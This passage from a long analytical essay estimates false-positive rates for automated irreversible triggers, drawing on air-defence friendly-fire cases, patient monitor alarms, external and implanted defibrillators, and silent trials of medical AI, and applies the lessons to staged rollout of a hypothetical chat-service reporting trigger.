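N × 3/(N × T) = 3/T,

which does not depend on N. Sixty years without a mistaken launch support an upper bound of 5% a year, whether there were ten alarms a year or a thousand. Counting the alarms that reached each stage of an official response does not help either, since multiplying the observed shares together still gives zero launches.

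In a simulation, splitting avoids this by running many copies of each case that reaches a high level, but each historical case happened only once. The bound of 3/T also assumes that every year is equally dangerous. People are much more likely to believe an alarm during a crisis than one in a quiet week, and most of the years in the record were quiet.

### Misidentifications since 2020

Governments have published findings on few recent misidentifications by air-defence crews. On January 8, 2020, an Iranian unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators reported that the crew had not realigned their launcher correctly after moving it, so the departing airliner appeared to be approaching the city. The operator classified it as a threat, could not reach the command centre and fired without permission.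 Canadian investigators later criticised the Iranian account as incomplete. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of human operators in air defence, discusses the case alongside the Patriot shootdowns.

In the other major case, on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group in the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Both aviators in the jet that was hit ejected safely. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles like those that Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching.

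The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the navy's investigation. The cruiser's IFF and Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions, had been failing intermittently. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was not working. A navy officer told reporters that the software problem behind the IFF failures affected ships across the fleet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

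Investigators still blamed the captain most. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to poor training, coordination and backup among the crew and does not mention the faulty equipment. A database compiled from such summaries would record this incident as purely human error.

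The table lists the four cases with official findings, starting with the one in which automation did the most.

| Incident | Main causes found | What was automated | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad missile criteria, no IFF reply, missing communications | Tracking and classification | To accept the classification and fire |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Misidentification by two batteries, broken launch procedure | Tracking and probably the initial classification | To confirm the classification and fire |
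| F/A-18s, 2024 | Faulty IFF and data link, poor coordination | Tracking and exchange of identification data | To classify the jets as missiles and fire |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Misaligned launcher, no contact with command | Radar tracking | To classify the airliner as a threat and fire |

In all four cases a person made the final decision, so none measures the false-positive rate of a fully automatic weapon. They show that a human check may catch few errors when the person has to rely on the same faulty information as the machine. In the Tornado case, the crew could have rejected the software's answer, but the radar display, the missing IFF reply and their training all supported it.

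Two more cases may belong in the table once their causes are public. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on March 1, 2026, and CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Janes notes an uncorroborated press report that a single Kuwaiti fighter jet shot down all three. If so, automated air defence may have played no part. On December 4, 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation is continuing, and nothing published shows whether software chose the target.

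### Missing incidents and missing exposure

An incident usually becomes public because it has a victim. The public learned only from the investigation, almost a year later, that the Gettysburg had also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire. The same few minutes can therefore be counted as one shootdown, two false decisions to fire, or three false identifications. All had the same causes, so they are closer to one independent failure than to three.

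A second malfunction can also hide a false positive. According to Business Insider, a German warship mistakenly fired at a US drone in February 2024, but the missiles missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned. A record of aircraft lost would omit this case.

Secrecy also keeps information out of the public record. Central Command took 20 months to release its findings on White's death, and in the meantime CBS-11 News (2004) had to investigate the shootdown without access to the army's inquiry. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, as are the army's inquiry reports on both Patriot shootdowns. The navy published its Gettysburg investigation with many conclusions blacked out. Outsiders can usually establish that an aircraft was lost, but rarely how many others the system handled correctly or how many mistakes a crew caught in time.

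Initial official figures may also be revised. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military and Raytheon claimed that Patriot had succeeded against up to 80% of its targets. Congressional auditors later found that it had intercepted at most four of 47 Iraqi Scud missiles, or 9%, according to the NBC News report. Those figures concern missed targets, but the military and Raytheon would also be the ones counting false positives.

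A calculated rate will be too low if incidents are missing or if it counts exposure that carried no risk. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the Gettysburg had operated with its carrier group on only seven. Counting all 45 days as safe operation would include 38 when the ship was away from the group whose jets it later fired on. On the night of the shootdown, jets were returning from combat while the ship expected more missiles, a combination that may have occurred only once or twice in that period.

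Patriot's record before 2003 has the same weakness. The system had been in service since the early 1980s, but a peacetime battery without permission to fire cannot shoot down the airliners it tracks, however often its software misclassifies them. War raises both the number of friendly aircraft in view and the willingness to shoot. A rate per year of service combines peace and war, so it depends mostly on how much of the record was peacetime.

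### What the Pentagon requires of testing

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets rules for automated weapons. It requires developers to verify hardware and software and to test each weapon under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who take countermeasures. Developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and test again after significant changes. Some new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Certain human-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from this approval but must still be tested.

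The 2023 directive sets no numerical limit on false positives. It does not specify how many friendly tracks a test must include, what confidence level is required, or whether the rate should be per track, per hour or per engagement. This makes some sense, because one figure could not suit both a ship's last-second gun defence and a missile that can reach airliners at high altitude. But a requirement to "minimise" false positives gives testers no threshold for failing a weapon. A developer could meet it with a test of 100 friendly tracks and no mistakes, which supports an upper bound of only about 3% on the false-positive rate.

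*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that weapons be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. It argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems that operators can do little about once a weapon is in the field. The Patriot record supports early certification, since the misclassifications had appeared in tests long before the war. But the army deployed the system anyway, which suggests that certification would also need a rule for acting on such results.

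A numerical requirement could be practical for the software's classifications, even though no one can test shootdowns. Suppose that 60 batteries ran in peacetime with their launchers disabled, and each tracked 500 civil and friendly military flights a day. They would record 1.35 million tracks in 45 days. If the software classified none of them as a missile, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be about 1 in 450,000 per track. This matches the earlier target per flight only if each flight passes one battery. Few aircraft would have dead transponders and few batteries would have missing codes, so testers would have to create those conditions deliberately and weight the results by how often they expect them in war.

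## Records from patient monitors and defibrillators

Hospitals already keep the kind of log that Patriot's operators lacked. A patient monitor or defibrillator can store the heart signal that triggered it, so experts can check afterwards whether the patient really had a dangerous rhythm. The devices differ in how much they do automatically. A bedside monitor only sounds an alarm, a public defibrillator usually prompts a rescuer to press its shock button, and an implanted defibrillator gives the shock automatically.

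### Alarms in intensive care

In March 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units. Over 31 days, the monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

Four nurse scientists then checked all 12,671 alarms of six audible types that concern heart rhythm. They compared the stored electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with blood pressure traces and medical records. When pairs of them judged the same 300 alarms separately, they agreed on 95%. They found that 11,251 of the alarms (88.8%) were false.

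Some press accounts applied the 88.8% figure to all 1.15 million heart-rhythm alarms recorded that month. About three-quarters of those were silent or minor alerts for early heartbeats, and nobody checked whether they were correct. The figure is also the share of checked alarms that were false, not the rate of false alarms per hour, which is the number of false alarms divided by the 48,173 hours of monitoring.

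| Alarm | Alarms checked | False share | Monitored hours per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% | 945 |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% | 91 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% | 14 |
| Pause in heartbeat | 2,239 | 88% | 25 |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% | 12 |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 97% | 40 |
| All six | 12,671 | 88.8% | 4.3 |

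The average of one false alarm every 4.3 hours is not typical of most patients, because one patient with a weak signal in most ECG traces accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. If all 5,725 were false, the other 460 patients had a false alarm about once every nine hours, and 80% of their alarms were false.

Defibrillators shock two of the rhythms in the table. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump no blood. In ventricular tachycardia, they beat too fast, sometimes too fast to pump properly. If every alarm for these two rhythms had triggered a shock, the average patient would have received a shock from a false alarm every 14 hours.

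Many of the errors were avoidable. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, at least one of the seven ECG traces showed a clear heartbeat, but the software did not use it. Poor signals accounted for only 9% of false alarms. Ordinary movement, such as brushing teeth, could look like ventricular tachycardia on six traces while the seventh showed a normal rhythm.

More recent papers mostly repeat ranges from older studies. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* cites studies in which 74% to 99% of alarms needed no attention, and *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, from 2026, reports that 80% to 99% are triggered incorrectly. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, staff need to act on fewer than 23% of alarms. These figures don't measure the same thing, because a correct alarm may still require no action. In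 San Francisco, one patient had 334 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, all for episodes that an implanted device ended. Among the other patients, only 12 of roughly 3,500 ventricular tachycardia alarms marked an episode that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. By that standard, more than 99% needed no treatment, although 87% of all the tachycardia alarms were false.

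### How false alarms weaken the human check

About nine in ten of the 12,671 alarms were false. Hospitals call the result of so many false alarms *alarm fatigue*, which an international standard for medical alarms associates with a delayed, inadequate or absent response. In a case that became public in 2010, a patient at a US hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate, and none of the staff on duty remembered hearing them. Federal investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue.

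*Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that, during a trial of monitors in a children's ward, false alarms led nurses to ignore the beeping, set the thresholds to extreme values or switch the alarms off. A false positive from a device that only gives warnings can therefore lead staff to miss a real problem later.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured how quickly staff responded to 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed the most serious alarms within 11 seconds and less serious ones within 132. Each additional second of typical delay corresponded to about five more alarms per hour for less serious alarms and 128 more for the most serious ones. Staff therefore seem to have kept responding quickly to the most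 serious alarms even when alarms were frequent, although one nurse compared the noise to "the boy who cried wolf". However, confirming an alarm at the monitor does not mean examining the patient, and Johansson and colleagues could not determine how many alarms were false.

A developer who relies on human review should therefore not assume that reviewers stay equally careful however many false positives they see. Reviewers who catch 95% of mistakes at five cases a day may catch a very different share at 187. Hospital staff get into the habit of dismissing alarms. Where nearly every case is correct, as with an accurate police-reporting trigger, reviewers could instead get into the habit of approving them.

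### The test standard for defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is the portable kind found in airports and ambulances. A rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the software analyses the heart signal for several seconds. If it detects a shockable rhythm, the device charges and either prompts the rescuer to press the shock button or, in some models, gives the shock automatically.

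*Automatic External Defibrillators for Public Access Defibrillation* (Kerber, Becker and colleagues, 1997) sets out the American Heart Association's test standard for this software. Developers still use its performance goals, as in the 2026 paper *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*. The goals for harmless inputs concern *specificity*, the share of non-shockable recordings for which the device advises no shock. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate per recording.

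Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator* reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration's 2020 approval summary for one defibrillator model, which made no errors on these recordings. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate, calculated from the results.

| Rhythm | Specificity goal | Minimum recordings | Minimum lower limit, 90% confidence | Philips recordings | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
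|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | above 99% | 100 | 97% | 300 | 1.0% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms with heartbeats | above 95% | 30 | 88% | 450 | 0.7% |
| Asystole | above 95% | 100 | 92% | 100 | 3.0% |

For normal rhythm, Philips reports a lower limit of 99.2% on specificity, or a false-positive rate of at most 0.8%, at the 90% confidence level the standard uses. At 95% confidence, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/300, or 1%, when there are no false positives in 300 recordings. Even a perfect score on 300 recordings therefore only just supports the claim that the specificity is above 99%.

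The standard requires even less, because its 99% goal applies to the observed result and a developer may test as few as 100 normal recordings. A device with a true false-positive rate of 2% would have a 13% chance of making no errors on 100 such recordings.

The test also used relatively clear cases, because three physicians had all agreed on the reference answer for each of these recordings. Philips separately tested 115 recordings of ventricular tachycardia that fell between the standard's shockable and non-shockable categories. The physicians disagreed on 71% of them. The device advised a shock for two of the 60 that the majority considered non-shockable.

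### What downloaded recordings show

AEDs store the heart signal and the advice they gave, so researchers can repeat the test on real emergencies. In Boston, a paramedic and a physician independently reviewed 3,448 stored rhythms from 1995 to 1997 and found two inappropriate shocks, according to *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001). The published sensitivity of 81% and the 130 missed shockable rhythms imply that about 2,760 of the rhythms were non-shockable.

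Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, found a much higher rate, with devices wrongly advising a shock in 44 of 3,310 analyses from 2012 to 2014. They attributed 28 of these errors to the operator or the circumstances and 15 to the device, and could not explain the remaining one.

Two studies come from the Paris Fire Brigade. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) covers adults, and *Automated external defibrillator* (Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues, 2025) covers patients under 18. Both teams included employees of the manufacturer, though outside physicians judged the rhythms.

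| Study | Non-shockable analyses | Wrong advice or shocks | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1995–1997 | about 2,760 | 2 | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| Zijlstra and colleagues | about 2,240 | 44 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Didon and colleagues | 1,720 | 10 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Menant and colleagues | 1,515 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The upper bounds treat every analysis as independent, but one patient usually contributes several, so the true bounds are somewhat looser. Menant and colleagues excluded recordings with electrical interference, pacemakers or chest compressions during the analysis, whereas Zijlstra and colleagues included errors caused by how people used the device, which were most of the errors they found. Counting only the 15 device errors lowers their rate from 2.0% to 0.7%, close to the result for adults in Paris.

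Normal rhythm, for which the standard is strictest, is rare in these emergencies. It accounted for only 16 of the 1,720 non-shockable analyses reported by Didon and colleagues. Most of the rest were asystole or abnormal rhythms, for which the standard allows an error rate of up to 5%. Reporting only the specificity on normal rhythm would therefore describe performance on the test recordings that matter least in use.

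Stored signals can also explain an error. All three false positives in children had unusually large T waves, the part of the ECG that appears as the heart recovers after each beat, and the software counted them as additional beats. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a man whose lower heart chambers briefly stopped beating while his upper chambers quivered. The device misclassified the quivering as ventricular fibrillation, and a shock followed. Its threshold for the size of such a signal was 0.08 millivolts, lower than on other models. A developer could test a higher threshold on the same recording.

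Didon and colleagues also measured how much a second check helps. Their software first analysed the heart signal during chest compressions, which distort it, and wrongly detected a shockable rhythm in 117 of 1,465 non-shockable cases. Rescuers then paused compressions so the software could analyse a clean signal before advising a shock, and only three of the 117 errors remained. The software's routine analyses of clean signals were wrong in about 3% of non-shockable cases, so we would expect three or four errors to remain if the two checks failed independently. Three errors are too few to prove independence, but removing the distortion clearly helped.

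### Arming the device only after a collapse

A false-positive rate of 2% would be intolerable in a device worn all day. If the device analysed a healthy wearer's heart once a minute, it would give 29 false shocks a day, or about one a day even at the Boston rate. An AED is usable at such rates because its instructions restrict it to people who are unconscious, not breathing normally and without a pulse.

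This restriction makes harmful inputs common. About a third of the analyses that Zijlstra and colleagues studied involved a shockable rhythm, so only 4% of all advice to shock was wrong.

It also changes how much harm an error can do. The approval summary lists as a possible harm that a mistaken shock could stop a heart that was still supporting life. A mistaken shock can do much less harm to a person without a pulse. Of the 44 wrong recommendations that Zijlstra and colleagues found, only two led to a shock that changed the patient's rhythm. If missing a shockable rhythm is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary shock, the rule for weighing the two losses favours a shock whenever the probability of a shockable rhythm exceeds about 5%.

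The rescuer checks whether the person is responsive and breathing, which adds evidence that the software can't get from the heart's electrical signal. Someone brushing their teeth might produce a signal that resembles ventricular tachycardia, but nobody would attach the pads to them. The Patriot crews had no independent evidence of this kind.

The largest effect is on exposure. *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2004) describes a trial in shopping centres, apartment blocks and similar places, where each site had a presumed cardiac arrest about once every 3.4 years. If a rescuer attaches an AED for ten minutes each time, the device is armed for about one minute in every 180,000.

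The trial trained about 11,000 volunteers to use AEDs at 496 sites and recorded no inappropriate shocks. However, people attempted only 162 resuscitations at those sites, so the upper bound on the rate of inappropriate shocks would be about 2% per patient even if an AED had analysed every patient. The same result gives an upper bound of about one inappropriate shock per 950 device-years, but the devices spent almost all of that time in cabinets.

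Leaving a device armed removes this protection. *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* describes a trial in which external defibrillators monitored hospital patients continuously and could shock them without waiting for a rescuer. The devices analysed 3,655 hours of heart signals and gave no inappropriate shocks. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one per 1,200 hours, or about seven a year for someone monitored all the time.

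The invented chat service could restrict its trigger similarly, for example by running it only on accounts that another user had reported. If the trigger then checked 100,000 benign messages a day instead of a billion, a false-positive rate of 1 in a million would produce one wrongful report every ten days instead of 1,000 a day. The rate would probably rise, though, because reported accounts are likely to contain more alarming messages. The company would have to measure the rate again on those accounts, and the trigger would miss any dangerous user whom nobody had reported.

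### Implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) must act without a rescuer. It continuously monitors the heart of a person at risk of sudden cardiac death, often for years. A *transvenous* ICD has a wire that runs through a vein into the heart, while a *subcutaneous* ICD has its wire under the skin of the chest. Cardiologists call a shock caused by a false positive an *inappropriate shock*.

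The PRAETORIAN and ATLAS trials randomly assigned patients to a subcutaneous or a transvenous ICD. The pooled analysis covers 1,342 patients with a median follow-up of 3.5 years. McIntyre (2025) reported that 2.5% of patients a year had a first inappropriate shock with a subcutaneous ICD, compared with 1.5% with a transvenous one, and called both rates "historically low".

These rates correspond to one first inappropriate shock per 40 or 67 years of wearing the device. The intensive-care monitors would have produced a false shock every 14 hours, about 25,000 to 40,000 times as often. The comparison is rough, because patients in intensive care are sicker and the trials counted only each person's first shock. The designers also had different aims, and the monitors could sound an alarm after six fast beats because a false alarm requires little more than a nurse's attention.

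A person's heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so the trial rates equal one inappropriate shock per 1.5 billion or 2.4 billion heartbeats. A rate of 2% a year can therefore look close to 1 in a billion when expressed per heartbeat. The per-heartbeat rate is not the error rate of a single decision, because an ICD analyzes many beats before each decision.

The two types give inappropriate shocks for different reasons. Subcutaneous ICDs were about 15 times as likely as transvenous ones to give a first inappropriate shock because they misread the heart's own signals, and eight times as likely to do so because of electrical interference or signals from other muscles. *Inappropriate therapy and shock rates* (Olde Nordkamp et al., 2024) names T waves as the main cause, which also caused errors in the AEDs used on children in Paris. For transvenous devices, the main cause is a fast rhythm that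 begins in the upper chambers and drives the lower ones. The device counts the beats correctly but misidentifies where they start.

The largest registry covers 237,627 people who received Medtronic ICDs between 2013 and 2024, with an average follow-up of 4.4 years. According to the American College of Cardiology's *How Many ICD Patients Receive Appropriate Shock Therapy By 10 Years?*, 4% had a first inappropriate shock within a year and 19% within ten. That works out to about 2% a year after the first year. The rate may be higher in the first year because some patients are especially prone to false detections, and because doctors adjust the settings after a first error.

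Three experts judged 595 randomly chosen episodes from that registry, and the researchers used those judgements to model the rest. If 20% of the sampled episodes were inappropriate, the sampling error alone would be about three percentage points either way. The model could add more error if it worked less well for rare kinds of episode.

In a smaller Hungarian study, *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection* (2025), a physician and an engineer reviewed the stored signals of all treated episodes and passed uncertain ones to a senior specialist. They found inappropriate treatment in 3.2% of patients with one kind of detection software and 4.4% with another. The paper gives both rates as "0.01% per patient-year", but 3.2% over a median of 2.4 years is more than 1% a year, so the figure should presumably be 0.01 per patient-year,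 a hundred times higher.

| Record | Patients | Follow-up | Inappropriate treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled trials, transvenous | 1,342 in both groups | median 3.5 years | first shock in 1.5% a year |
| Pooled trials, subcutaneous | 1,342 in both groups | median 3.5 years | first shock in 2.5% a year |
| Medtronic registry | 237,627 | mean 4.4 years | first shock in 4% by 1 year, 19% by 10 |
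| Two Hungarian hospitals | 557 | median 2.4 years | shock or pacing in 3.2% and 4.4% |
| Seven US health systems, implants from 2006–2009 | 2,540 | median 27 months | shock or pacing in 12% by 3 years |

The last two rows also include *antitachycardia pacing*, a series of small electrical pulses that can end a fast rhythm without a shock. The older US figure is much higher than the others. This fits the decline over a decade that *Temporal incidence of appropriate and inappropriate therapy* (2021) found in Danish patients.

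### Waiting longer before a shock

Much of the improvement came from changing two settings. An ICD measures the intervals between heartbeats and begins treatment when the heart has exceeded a set rate for a set time. Doctors used to choose low rates and short times because they believed any delay could be fatal. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* describes how randomized trials overturned this view.

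A higher rate threshold excludes many fast rhythms from the upper chambers, which often stay below 200 beats a minute. A longer detection time lets short episodes end by themselves. In the San Francisco alarms, 85% of the true episodes of ventricular tachycardia lasted less than ten seconds, excluding the patient with 334 episodes.

In the ADVANCE III trial, standard defibrillators began treatment when 18 of the last 24 intervals between heartbeats were too short, and the others when 30 of the last 40 were. At 200 beats a minute, 18 intervals take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks without causing more patients to faint.

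Waiting for several detections in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because a loose electrode or a moving arm affects many beats at once. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, a 2026 paper on portable heart monitors, reports a false-positive rate of 4.7% per beat, or about 4,700 false alarms a day. With independent errors, requiring five detections in a row would leave one false alarm in about 44 days. The paper instead estimates a reduction of about 90%, to just under 500 a day.

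The MADIT-RIT trial assigned 1,500 patients to three groups, with device settings given in *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. In the high-rate group, the device ignored rhythms below 200 beats a minute and waited 2.5 seconds before treating faster ones. In the delayed group, it waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute and 12 seconds at 200 to 249. The third group had conventional settings. *Optimal Strategies* reports a hazard ratio of 0.21 for inappropriate shocks compared with conventional settings, meaning they occurred at about a fifth of the rate. The hazard ratio for death was 0.45.

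The lower death rate in MADIT-RIT among patients whose devices acted less often fits with an earlier trial, MADIT II, in which patients who received inappropriate shocks had about twice the risk of death. The MADIT II result alone does not show that the shocks caused the deaths, because a failing heart is also more likely to produce the rhythms that trigger inappropriate shocks. MADIT-RIT is stronger evidence because it assigned the settings at random, but it cannot separate the effect of fewer shocks from that of less pacing, since the new settings reduced both.

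Randomized trials of higher rate thresholds did not show the feared increase in misses, as they found no significant difference in fainting. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. About 2% a year received inappropriate treatment, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. Only 1.9% of patients had symptoms from untreated rhythms between 170 and 220. Raising a threshold usually reduces false positives but increases misses, but here many of the untreated episodes would have ended harmlessly.

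Hospitals have been slow to adopt the safer settings. In *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, Saleh, Arnold and colleagues examined 1,815 European ICDs implanted from 2018 to 2022 and found that 69% did not meet the recommended standard. This could help explain why the Medtronic registry shows more inappropriate shocks in the first year than the pooled trials do. A false-positive rate applies to the settings the developer tested, and users may choose others.

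*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes asking the patient for confirmation through a phone app before treatment. A conscious patient could say that nothing was wrong, which would give the device some of the information that a rescuer gives an AED. The device would still have to treat a patient who did not answer, so the app would not help someone who was asleep or had left the phone in another room.

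### Stored signals and known exposure

These records allow rate estimates that the Patriot record does not, mainly because the exposure is known. Hospitals know when each patient received an ICD, and remote monitoring shows whether it is still working. For Patriot, even the number of friendly tracks is unknown. The pooled ICD trials followed 1,342 patients for about 3.5 years each, or about 4,700 patient-years in total. At the reported rates, about 90 patients would have had a first inappropriate shock, which is enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 20% at 95% confidence.

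The devices in the Medtronic registry ran for about 9 billion hours in total. If they had given no inappropriate shocks, the upper bound on their rate would have been about 1 in 3 billion per hour, below the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft. However, collecting those hours exposed patients to whatever errors the devices made.

Someone other than the operator can judge each case from the stored signal. Menant and colleagues hid the children's outcomes from their reviewers, so a death could not influence the verdict. The Patriot investigators, by contrast, began with aircraft they already knew were friendly. Medical researchers can also reread old recordings when criteria change, or run new software on them.

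Physicians who review recordings may disagree about borderline rhythms, and researchers often exclude recordings that the reviewers cannot classify. Didon and colleagues excluded 362 of 3,506 analyses for this and other reasons. They found ten false positives in the rest, so ten more among the excluded analyses would have doubled the count.

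## Why rates measured before deployment fail in use

The registries of implanted defibrillators exist because doctors have implanted the devices for years. The developer of a new trigger has to rely on tests and calculations to decide whether to switch it on, because no such record exists yet. A false-positive rate obtained that way can be correct for the test and still be far below the rate in use.

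### Inputs that differ from the test

Even a seemingly trivial change can ruin a detector. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes software that reads ultrasound scans of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original scans, it wrongly flagged 31% of those without an obstruction. The team then ran it on new patients for five months without showing the results to their doctors. It wrongly flagged all 387 scans of unobstructed kidneys, a false-positive rate of 100%.

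The new patients were younger, but correcting for age made almost no difference. The main cause was that the original scans were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new scans to JPEG reduced the false-positive rate to about 70%, and after the software was retrained on them, the rate was 46% in a second trial. Kwong and colleagues call the final performance robust because the software again gave obstructed kidneys higher scores than healthy ones. At the threshold they had chosen, though, it still made more false positives than in the original test. The random fifth could not have revealed the problem, because its files had the same format as the training files.

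Developers can allow for known differences, such as NeuralHash's higher collision rate on faces, by testing each kind of input separately. For unknown differences, the usual remedy is shadow operation, which medical researchers call a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to gather local evidence on performance and safety, and describes the lack of such evidence as a major gap.

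Most published trials found smaller losses than the kidney study. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. They generally ranked cases several percentage points worse than they had on old records, possibly because some data in the research archive were unavailable in the live system. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested software that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 for current side effects in old notes and 0.72 in three months of live notes, although the live score also covered their severity and cause. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes a model predicting deaths in hospital that ranked patients as well in live use as in old records, even though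 the share who died had fallen by nearly half.

None of these trials was large enough to establish a tiny false-positive rate. Even if Gallifant and colleagues had found no false positives in their 884 live notes, the upper bound on the rate would have been 0.3%. There is also no agreed way to run such a trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 and found no formal guidelines. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that the studies varied greatly in how they measured success.

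### What a quiet month can miss

A service that receives 100 million benign inputs a day can collect, in a month, the 3 billion needed to rule out a false-positive rate of 1 in a billion. A weapon that receives 1,000 a day would need about 8,200 years, or eight years with pooled records from a thousand identical weapons.

Even 3 billion inputs may all come from an unusually calm period. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent deployment from May 22 to June 24, 2020, in which about 10% of the X-rays came from patients whose condition worsened within 96 hours, compared with 20% in the earlier test set. A longer trial covering a new wave of infections would have had a different mix again.

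For a rare trigger the effect can be much larger. Suppose that twice a year a terrorist attack fills the invented chat service with violent messages for three days. On those days one benign message in a million sets off the trigger, compared with one in 100 billion on other days. A month of shadow operation has about a five-in-six chance of missing both attacks. If it does, it will probably produce no false positives in 30 billion messages, which seems to support a bound of 1 in 10 billion. The true rate over the year is about 1 in 60 million, more than 160 times that bound, and nearly all of the 6,000 or so wrongful reports fall on the six attack days.

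The rule of three fails here because all 30 billion messages come from the same calm month. To estimate how often attacks cause wrongful reports, the company has to count attacks rather than messages. It would need to see 60 attacks without a wrongful report to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 20 causes one. At two attacks a year, that would take 30 years.

The company can shorten the wait by replaying stored messages from past attacks and weighting the results by how often attacks happen. In medicine, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also calls for stress tests on unusual images before a system influences treatment. But replay covers only the kinds of crisis that have already happened, and a test with reporting disabled can't show how people will behave once they know about the reports. Some might send threats from an enemy's account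 to get that person reported.

### Acting on a growing share of inputs

After a successful shadow period, a developer can enable the action for a small share of inputs and leave the rest in shadow operation. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes a similar staged process at Duke University, where a model must pass tests on old records and then run silently on live ones before it enters routine care.

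Splitting the traffic this way helps with an irreversible trigger because evidence accumulates from all of the traffic while only a small share of users faces the risk. The table shows one possible schedule for the invented service, which receives a billion benign messages a day.

| Clean shadow operation | Upper bound on the rate | Share of messages with reporting enabled | Wrongful reports at the upper bound |
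|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 100 days |
| 30 days | 1 in 10 billion | 10% | 1 in 100 days |
| 300 days | 1 in 100 billion | 100% | 1 in 100 days |

Because the share of traffic grows only as fast as the record, the expected harm if the false-positive rate is at its upper bound stays the same. But the schedule assumes that next month's messages will resemble last month's. An attack on the 31st day would break that assumption when a tenth of the traffic was already exposed. The company could suspend reporting whenever traffic looks unusual, but those may be the days when it most wants to find a real threat.

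### When the safety argument is wrong

Every bound so far depends on an argument, such as that the test messages were representative or that a simulation covered every failure region. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the event, then

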